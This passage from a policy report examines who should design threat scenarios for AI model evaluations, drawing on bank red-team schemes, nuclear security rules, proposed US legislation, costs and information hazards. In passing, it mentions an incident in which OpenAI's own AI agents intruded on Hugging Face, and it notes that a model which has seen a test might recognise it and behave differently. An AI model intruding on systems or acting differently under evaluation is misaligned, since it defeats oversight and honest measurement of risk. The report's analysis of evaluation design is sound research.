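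Groom has a point, since banks also give their testers inside knowledge to make up for a lack of time. But an operator that helps plan the attack knows where its own defences are weak and has a reason to avoid them. The commissioners also went further than their staff, who, according to Nuclear News, had recommended two exercises and an option to increase the operator's role in developing scenarios. Under the approved plan, the NRC observes a single exercise that the operator conducts.

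A broader proposal followed in June. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many detailed security rules with more flexible ones and change unrelated requirements such as drug testing. The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, its chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the old rules reflected the threats of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money".

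If every developer had to test against the same official definition of the attacker, no developer could choose an easy one, and outsiders could compare the results. But companies would have a strong reason to lobby the regulator over the definition, and it would need frequent revision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the threat to nuclear plants every six months but changed its definition only twice between the late 1970s and 2006. That might be often enough for attacks on a building, but attackers who use AI models gain new abilities every few months.

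### Disputes that affect trust

An independent supplier still depends on what people inside the company tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak connected the dismissal to METR, the outside evaluator.

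OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which the intruders were a group of OpenAI's own AI agents. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers also defended Balesni, who had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. They wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material.

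OpenAI disputes this account. It says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not explained what the researchers shared or which rules they broke, so the public can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish someone for leaking secrets, even to an evaluator it invited.

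Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the three researchers fear that OpenAI's handling of them has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, outside evaluators could get less information even though their contracts have not changed, because staff who aren't sure what they may share will probably share less. A threat intelligence provider would face the same risk, since it would need staff to explain what the model can do and how people have tried to misuse it.

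The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon raises doubts about how independent a government supplier of threat intelligence would be. The Next Web reported in October that the conflict began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

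*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026, explains that a court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

This dispute is about how the military may use Claude, but it could also affect evaluations. Defence and intelligence agencies hold much of the best evidence about hostile states, and an evaluator of Anthropic's models might need that evidence. Officials may hesitate to share secrets with a company that their own government calls a security risk, and Anthropic could suspect that an unusually demanding scenario was meant as punishment. A government can therefore be financially independent of a developer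 and still have a reason to treat it unfairly.

### What Congress is considering

In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter (ARI, 2026) also called for mandatory independent audits. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

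The proposals differ on who would do the testing. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a fourth version, a draft that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers before Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Sets safety standards and can block a release |
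| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve a model before its release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Can block a dangerous model but sets no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators, who can certify themselves | Must ask a court to block a model; cannot set standards for models or evaluators |

The original FRONTIER Act dates from July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it requires independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Hashim says the bill would require evaluators to meet standards and hold a licence, a form of accreditation.

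Anthropic's draft contains no such requirement. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that auditors would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Threat intelligence providers could compete in the same way if developers were free to hire any provider. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

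Hashim thinks the draft reflects the government's treatment of Anthropic and the company's wish to protect itself. If so, the Pentagon dispute has already affected what Anthropic wants from a regulator. The company has some reason to fear that officials would misuse the power to set standards, but removing that power would also remove the authority to reject a poor evaluator or a weak test.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals in Congress, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would make the testers independent of the developer. But if the government's evaluators also chose which attackers to test for, the same people would do both jobs, as at AISI. The other two bills would bring in outside organisations but might not separate the two jobs either. Hashim and colleagues mention no rule in any of the bills about who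 should write the threat scenarios, so that job could stay with the developer or pass to the evaluators or the regulator.

### Zhang's alternative

Zhang would still let the developer describe the attacker, but would make the description public and have an outsider check it. The developer would fill in all six fields of Zhang's attacker profile in its frontier safety framework. It would then explain, in the document that accompanies each new model, how its evaluations took each field into account.

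An independent body would audit both steps. It would first check whether the framework covered all six fields well enough, and repeat this check whenever the developer changed its profiles. Each time the developer released a frontier model, the body would check whether the evaluations had followed the published profiles. Zhang bases the idea on ISO 9001, a quality management standard under which outside auditors certify companies. ISO 9001 runs on a three-year cycle, but profile changes and model releases would trigger Zhang's audits, so a developer that released four frontier models in a year would face four release checks.

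The same body could keep a public registry of attacker profiles and evaluation results, leaving out dangerous details. Zhang compares it to the American Economic Association's registry, where economists can record the plan of an experiment in advance. The registry would record and date each profile before anyone knew the results, so a developer could not quietly switch to a weaker attacker afterwards. It would also show which kinds of attacker nobody had tested, for example if every developer had chosen a lone amateur with little money.

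This would require much less change than bringing in an independent scenario writer, because developers already publish frameworks and reports on their models. It would also be weaker, because Zhang's auditor would check that a profile was complete and that the tests matched it, but would not have to decide whether it was the right profile. A developer could describe an implausibly weak attacker in great detail, test the model against that attacker and pass both audits. In TIBER-EU, the test manager could reject such a scenario before the test began. Under Zhang's plan, critics could object once the profile was public, but the developer could ignore them.

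The auditor's independence would matter too. Companies normally pay for their own ISO 9001 audits, and Zhang doesn't specify who would pay for these. If developers did, Bullock's warning about cheap and undemanding audits would also apply. The registry would offer some protection, because outsiders could compare the published profiles with the evaluations and notice if an auditor approved everything.

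## Cost, delay and the supply of qualified providers

Anyone who commissioned independent scenarios for AI models would have to pay and wait for them. The financial schemes have dealt with both for years, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for what a typical CBEST or TIBER-EU test costs. The ECB says tests are normally three years apart because of the resources and costs involved.

### What the tests cost

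The best available figures come from central banks that have bought tests. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Tender for a Framework Agreement on the delivery of TIBER-DK related services* (2023) covers four years of tests on the bank's own systems. The total value is 6 million Danish kroner (about €800,000) before tax, up from an initial estimate of 5 million kroner. The notice doesn't give the number of tests. At the normal interval, four years would include one or two, at €400,000 to €800,000 each. The bank may have spent less, because the value of such an agreement is often a ceiling.

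Italy's central bank expects to pay a similar sum. Banca d'Italia's *Restricted procedure for the acquisition of TLPT campaigns* (2026) has an estimated value of €980,000, again with the number of tests unspecified.

Neither notice prices threat intelligence separately, but the ECB's minimum team sizes and suggested timetable allow a rough estimate. Two intelligence staff working for four to six weeks put in 8 to 12 person-weeks. Three testers who plan for two or three weeks and attack for twelve put in 42 to 45. If everyone worked full time at the same rate, intelligence would make up 16% to 21% of the bill, or about €130,000 to €170,000 of the Danish contract. The true share could be higher, because the intelligence provider keeps helping during the attack, or lower, because the testers must also write their report and replay the attack afterwards. The share is probably higher in CBEST,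 which allows about 10 weeks for intelligence and 14 for testing.

The contract price doesn't include the cost of the firm's own staff or of any damage to its live systems. The authority also bears some of the cost. The European Commission considers it valuable to have at least two test managers on every test. In *Varying shades of red*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong (2019) found that the tests take so many resources that some authorities play a smaller part in them and concentrate on supervision.

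### The shortage of providers

When the European supervisory authorities consulted on the rules for DORA tests, respondents objected strongly to the requirements for testers and intelligence providers. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, issued by Malta's financial regulator (MFSA) in June 2026, quotes the authorities' summary that most respondents thought the requirements "too strict considering the limited availability of these providers on the existing market". This is weak evidence by itself, because firms that have to buy a service naturally prefer looser rules about who may sell it. But Banca d'Italia, which has less reason to complain, studied the Italian market in May 2026 and, according to the MFSA, also found a shortage of skilled professionals and a concentrated market.

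The Danish tender shows the problem. Danmarks Nationalbank received three bids by its deadline in February 2023, and none fully complied with its conditions. It cancelled the procedure and negotiated with the same three bidders. It signed with its main supplier, WithSecure, in April and with a second, NCC Group, in November, nine months after the original deadline. The supplier had to have consultants who knew Danish, and it had to have already delivered both the intelligence and the attack for an important Danish financial institution under the Danish scheme. The bids may have failed on a formality, but only a company already in the market could meet the requirement for earlier Danish work.

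EU law creates a milder version of the same obstacle. An intelligence provider needs three references from earlier assignments related to penetration testing and red teaming, and external testers need five. The MFSA says few companies can yet show experience of the compulsory tests, because DORA introduced them only recently. It therefore suggests that experience under foreign schemes can serve as supporting evidence. It considers CBEST and a Canadian scheme the closest to TIBER-EU, and schemes in Hong Kong and Singapore less close because regulators don't lead them in the same way. Firms and authorities must still assess each provider individually.

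Authorities have often responded to a shortage of qualified providers by relaxing their requirements. According to Bird & Bird's *DORA*, the European authorities made the requirements for testers and intelligence providers more flexible after the consultation, and raised some of the thresholds that determine which firms must be tested. Kleijmeer and colleagues report that Hong Kong stopped requiring accreditation in 2018, provided that someone carefully assesses and documents a provider's expertise. Singapore lets firms use their own staff for both intelligence and testing because few people in the country have the skills.

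Singapore's solution gives up the outside view of the attacker that TIBER-EU always requires. A shortage of providers can also weaken independence without any change in the rules. Danmarks Nationalbank bought intelligence and testing together, so each of its two suppliers does both jobs. TIBER-EU permits this if the teams are separate, but the tested firm then depends on one company to keep them apart. A concentrated market also makes it harder to follow the ECB's advice to change providers for every test, especially since a company that has sold the firm other security services may have a conflict of interest.

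The supply of qualified providers for AI evaluations would probably be smaller still. A provider would need to understand both attackers and AI models, and almost none could offer three references for this work, because developers normally write their own scenarios. Cybersecurity companies could at least adapt an existing service. For biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret and there are few past attacks to study, there is probably no commercial market.

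### A bank test beside a series of model releases

Suppose a bank receives its letter from the authority on 1 January and takes until the deadline at the end of June to prepare. The provider then works for four to six weeks, and the testers plan for two or three. The European Commission states in the regulation that the attack should last at least 12 weeks, a minimum based on experience with TIBER-EU. The attack would therefore end in November at the earliest, before anyone had written a report.

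Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The table shows how many models Google would release during each stage of a bank test at that pace.

| Stage | Length | Models released |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 26 weeks | About 15 |
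| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | 2 or 3 |
| Planning the attack | 2 to 3 weeks | 1 or 2 |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | About 7 |
| Total | 44 to 47 weeks | 25 to 27 |

The totals are probably far too high because they are projected from seven busy weeks. Even at a quarter of that pace, Google would release six models during one bank test and more than 20 in the three years before the next test.

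Most of this delay does not come from separating the scenario writers from the testers. The attack takes months because people are working through a bank's live systems in secret, whereas a model can get through a simulated network like Zero Energy in hours. Much of the preparation is spent agreeing the scope with the authority and the board. Separation adds the four to six weeks of intelligence work and the time to hire the provider. A developer could shorten the hiring with a standing contract. The ECB lets banks use such contracts to avoid a full tender, although Denmark's experience shows that setting one up can be slow.

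Supporters of independent intelligence have a good reply to concerns about the remaining delay: testers don't need new intelligence for every model. A criminal gang's money, skills and aims stay much the same from one month to the next, even if a developer releases a new model in between. A provider could write a set of scenarios once and let testers use it on several models in a row, which would also keep the results comparable. Because the provider would be studying attackers rather than the model, it could do much of the work while the developer was still training the model.

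The reply works less well when a model has gained an important new ability. A group may have long wanted to attack power companies but been unable to write the necessary exploits, so a provider might reasonably leave it off the list in January. If a model released in June can write those exploits, the group becomes one of the attackers that matter most, and a test based on January's list would miss it. Evaluators would have to notice the change themselves or ask the provider to review the list.

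How often the provider should update its intelligence is a matter of judgement. The US nuclear regulator reviews threats every six months, and Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. An update that takes four to six weeks would fit either timetable, but not a rule that required fresh intelligence before each release.

### Sharing a threat report between tests

Some countries already avoid repeating part of the intelligence work by offering every provider the same generic threat landscape report on the financial sector's attackers. The European Commission makes using such a report optional, but Danmarks Nationalbank required its suppliers to base their intelligence reports on the Danish one.

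The most obvious saving is time. If ten banks in one country each hire a provider, a shared report saves ten teams from researching the same criminal groups, so each team can spend more of its few weeks on the bank itself. The ECB says providers should not use information from a bank's test in their services for anyone else, so a provider can't just reuse its last client's report. A shared report gives every provider the same general knowledge without exposing any bank.

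It also makes the choice of attackers a little more independent of the tested firm, because the authority supplies the starting point. A provider that wanted to please its client would find it harder to leave out an attacker the authority had described as a serious threat.

The disadvantage is that a mistake in the shared report can affect every test. If the report omits a type of attacker, ten separate providers may overlook it. The report could also anchor the providers, as a previous provider's report can, so changing providers would bring less variety. An outdated report can do more harm when many firms rely on it.

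Sharing intelligence reports could save AI developers more than it saves banks, because much of a bank's report concerns the bank itself and is useless to anyone else. Attackers who might misuse one developer's model would mostly be interested in its competitors' models too, so a single report on criminal groups could serve all twelve developers in Zhang's survey. Each developer would still need to add what its own model can do and how people have tried to misuse it.

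### What AI evaluations cost, and who would pay

The published costs of AI evaluations are mostly for computing, and they are tiny compared with the price of a bank test. At the median cost of $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000. That excludes AISI's five months of work on the range, the cost of which it hasn't published. There is also no public price for the large uplift trials, which involve recruiting participants and, in biology, providing a laboratory.

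Independent intelligence therefore looks more expensive when the evaluation itself is quick and cheap. Four to six weeks would have added roughly a fifth to a quarter to the time AISI spent on Zero Energy, a range it can use for many models. For a developer that downloads a free set of questions and runs it overnight, the intelligence would cost far more than the test.

If developers had to pay the providers, as banks do, a bill of €150,000 would hardly affect Google but could be a serious obstacle for a start-up or a university group. Studying attackers costs no less when the developer is small, so smaller developers would pay a larger share of their income. DORA avoids part of this problem by testing mainly large or important firms, but that is harder to copy for AI, where a small company may release a dangerous model. It would make more sense to base exemptions on what a model can do than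 on the size of the company, but somebody would first have to test the model to know whether it qualified.

Open-weight developers have more reason than other developers to find out about attackers before release, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. This also makes a six-week delay easier to justify. They would need less testing of safeguards, since an attacker with a private copy can remove many of them, but more testing of what an attacker could do by retraining the model. They may earn nothing from most users, however, which makes the cost of testing harder to recover.

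A government could pay for a shared report and offer it to every developer, as authorities do for banks. Outside organisations already cover some of the cost of evaluations. METR, for example, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment. EU rules let financial firms that use the same IT supplier take part in a pooled test, with one firm handling the documents and the common parts of the risk assessment. Companies that adapt the same open-weight model could divide the work in a similar way, but they would have to agree on who was responsible for an ability that only one company's version had and that the original developer might never have seen.

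## Information hazards: what shared scenarios could give away

Sharing scenarios between tests saves money, but it also means more people see them. A scenario based on good evidence describes an attack that could work, what it would require, and the steps at which earlier attackers failed. Evaluators need this information to test whether a model helps with those steps. Attackers could also use it to avoid approaches that have failed or to decide what to ask a model.

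In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a classification of what he called information hazards, the risks that true information will cause harm, or enable somebody to cause harm, once it spreads. Better threat intelligence makes a leak worse, because a scenario full of invented obstacles would mislead attackers as much as testers.

Bostrom distinguished several types of information hazard. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, but so can a general idea without the details, or drawing attention to facts that are already public. A threat scenario can carry all three hazards at once, so removing the technical details solves only part of the problem. Even a provider that worked entirely from published articles would draw attention to the few that matter.

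Biosecurity researchers Gregory Lewis and colleagues recommended in 2019 that scientists consider information hazards before they start work, when they can still choose not to create the information. They also advised scientists to weigh how much the information would help people with good and bad aims, and to disclose it in whatever way favours people with good aims. By that standard, a report that goes to twelve developers should leave out details that only three testers will use.

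### Three ways a scenario can leak

Attackers would gain most from learning which attacks are feasible and where other people got stuck. How much they gain depends on the level of detail. Google DeepMind's team published the average share of an attack's cost that goes into each broad phase, which is of little use to a criminal. An account of the exact technical problem that a particular group failed to solve, and how close the group came, would be far more useful.

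A scenario can also leak to the developer, who may then train the model or its safeguards towards the test. Staff who know that a test is about a gang attacking a hospital may, in good faith, teach the safeguards to recognise such requests. The model would then refuse in the test but might still help the same gang attack a school. The European Commission gives a similar reason for hiding a bank test from the defenders: staff who knew about it would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

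Finally, a scenario can accidentally end up in the text that developers collect to train their models. A model that has read the questions and answers may pass by remembering them. This would lead evaluators to overestimate its abilities, whereas a developer that prepares its safeguards for the test makes the model look safer than it is. A model that has seen the test might also recognise it and behave differently. In either case, nobody could fairly compare its score with that of an older model that had never seen the questions.

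Some test authors add a "canary", a unique string of characters that helps developers find the document and remove it from their training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody has copied the questions without it.

### How the financial schemes keep a test secret

CBEST and TIBER-EU keep tests secret mainly to make them realistic, but also because the documents list a firm's weaknesses. Under the EU rules, only the control team, the firm's management body, the threat intelligence provider, the testers and the authority may know about a test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* recommends that the control group usually include only one expert for each system under test. According to the Bank, the firm needs the regulators' approval to add or remove a member.

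Both schemes use code names for tested firms. The ECB requires everyone involved to use the firm's code name. In CBEST, the code name should have no connection with the firm's real name, so that a lost document does not immediately reveal whose weaknesses it describes.

The intelligence provider has to be discreet as well, because defenders might notice someone studying their systems. The Bank of England tells providers to avoid direct contact with the firm's systems as far as possible. It also recommends assessing the firm's own threat intelligence staff only after the attack, since questions beforehand could alert them. Within the firm, only the control group sees the final intelligence reports until the assessment is over. The group removes personal information and technical details, such as system names, before the regulator sees the reports.

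A CBEST firm must tell the regulator immediately if secrecy fails or the control group suspects that it has. Providers must separately report any firm they suspect of tipping off its security staff, which the Bank treats as manipulation of the test.

In TIBER-EU, members of the control team are at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. If an employee notices the testers, the team can stop the alarm from spreading, for example to the police. With the test managers' agreement, it can also tell that employee about the test. If these steps fail, the test may have to continue openly, or it may lose its official recognition.

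These rules only have to work until the attack is over, when the defenders learn what happened and the firm can fix its weaknesses. In CBEST, a provider that discovers a major vulnerability must tell the control group at once, and the group may fix it even before the attack. The testers can then simulate the old weakness so that the repair doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

A scenario about misuse of an AI model may stay dangerous for much longer than one about a bank's security, because the bank can replace a weak password but nobody can change which step of making a weapon is the hardest.

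### One more party, but less for each to know

A separate intelligence provider is another organisation that could lose sensitive material. The European Commission requires control teams to treat the provider's access to such material as a risk. That access can be extensive, since a firm in CBEST may tell the provider the names of secret projects and assets so that the provider can look for breaches the firm doesn't know about.

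The ECB wants contracts to require security at least as strict as the firm's own, and to cover destroying data and reporting breaches. Those terms protect one firm's secrets, but a provider that wrote scenarios for every major AI developer would be a much more attractive target for spies.

Separating the roles also allows each party to receive less information. The provider could keep its sources to itself, the testers could receive only the tasks, and the developer could receive only the results. Only the provider would then know the full reasoning behind the scenario.

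The financial schemes are less restrictive. They limit who inside the firm knows about the test, but CBEST testers receive the full intelligence reports. This makes sense when testers may have to change their route halfway through, because with only a list of tasks they would find it harder to tell whether the new route still represented the same attacker.

Keeping the tasks from the developer is also hard, because an evaluator who uses the developer's service sends every task to the developer's computers. Unless the developer lets the evaluator run the model elsewhere, the evaluator has to trust the developer's promise not to read or keep the tasks.

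### What AI evaluators keep back

California's law on frontier AI lets developers remove passages from the documents it requires them to publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and tell readers, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

Evaluators also keep test questions private, as Irregular does with its simulated organisations. LAB-Bench published about 80% of its biology questions and held back the rest, roughly 480. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones before.

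Developers can publish test results while keeping the questions private. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting in gpt-oss-120b, which it released in 2025 for anyone to download. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models, and the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Policymakers can see from these scores that the downloadable model was nearly as capable as the closed one, and attackers get no instructions from them. But the scores don't show whether the questions covered the problems that would stop a real attacker.

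Some testing for nuclear weapons risks takes place in classified settings. The US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024, and later helped the company build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic's staff a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing its secrets. Anthropic tested the filter on artificial conversations, so it did not have to hand over those of its users. In early trials, the filter sorted about 96% of the artificial conversations correctly.

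This is close to how a threat-led bank test divides roles. But outsiders can't judge whether the warning signs are the right ones, and a filter that recognises artificial conversations may do worse against a real weapons programme that is trying to hide its purpose.

### Why biology and chemistry are harder

Much of the knowledge in a typical cyber scenario is already public. Defenders rely on catalogues such as ATT&CK, and hiding them would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. When researchers find a new software flaw, they can tell the manufacturer privately and publish the details after users have had time to install a fix.

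Biological weapons often have no equivalent fix. A vaccine or treatment can take years to develop, and a disease may spread before anyone understands what happened. Stelling and colleagues warn that such harms could be irreversible, which leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, but publishing a scenario about them would not give defenders a quick fix either.

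Information about failure is also more useful in these fields. A hacker can often retry an attack within minutes at almost no cost. Someone making a weapon may lose weeks of work and expensive materials with each failed experiment, and every new purchase increases the risk of getting caught. A report explaining which step failed and why could spare that person much of the work, expense and risk.

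Cyber and biological scenarios differ in degree. Some cyber scenarios are also dangerous to share, especially if they concern industrial equipment that operators rarely update, or flaws like those that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography. But evaluators have plenty of evidence about most cyberattacks that is fairly safe to share, whereas there is little evidence about biological attacks, and the most useful parts of it are the most dangerous to share.

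### What outsiders can still check

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. In 2013 researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the researchers believed, but it made their mistake harder for others to find. A secret threat scenario could contain a similar error, such as assuming that attackers still face an obstacle they overcame years ago, and only a handful of people could notice it.

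Secrecy can also be an excuse for weak work. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve developers' safety frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. It was often unclear who had the final say on pausing development. No attacker would benefit from knowing who at a company makes that decision, so information hazards do not explain these gaps.

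Several compromises reveal part of a test without giving away the rest.

| Compromise | Example | What outsiders can judge | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the attacker and the assumptions, but withhold the tasks | Zhang's proposed registry | Whether the attacker is plausible | That the tasks match the attacker's real obstacles |
| Publish harmless substitute questions | WMDP, a public multiple-choice test | The questions and the answers | That the score says something about the dangerous task |
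| Publish anonymised lessons from many tests | The Bank of England's CBEST reports | Which attackers and weaknesses are common | That each test was well designed |
| Let a trusted outsider read the secret material | GAO's review of the nuclear threat definition | The reviewer's conclusions | The reviewer's competence and independence |

Zhang's profile of the lone graduate researcher shows why describing an attacker in public can be fairly safe. It lists the person's training, money, time and access to a university laboratory, but no method. A reader could object that the researcher has too little money or should have had help, without learning anything about how to make a weapon. Zhang also allows a range in each field where the facts are uncertain, which reveals less about what an intelligence agency knows than an exact figure would.

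WMDP uses substitute questions about knowledge related to weapons, with sensitive material removed before publication. This makes the test, which Ho and Berg compared to a science quiz, easy to check but less informative.

The financial sector publishes general findings and withholds the details. The ECB recommends sharing generic threat reports widely with the sector and, if possible, having the national intelligence agency review them. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) aims to make the lessons from CBEST tests available to every British financial firm. Criminals can read it too, but it describes common weaknesses without identifying the banks that have them.

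GAO's review went further into the secret material than any of these. Its investigators could compare the nuclear regulator's decisions with the intelligence behind them, and they published their criticism without naming the disputed weapons. Nobody could tell from a published attacker profile alone whether an AI evaluation's tasks matched it, but a reviewer with similar access could check. A reviewer chosen by the developer, or by the agency that wrote the scenario, would have less freedom than GAO to say that the evaluators had tested for the wrong attacker.
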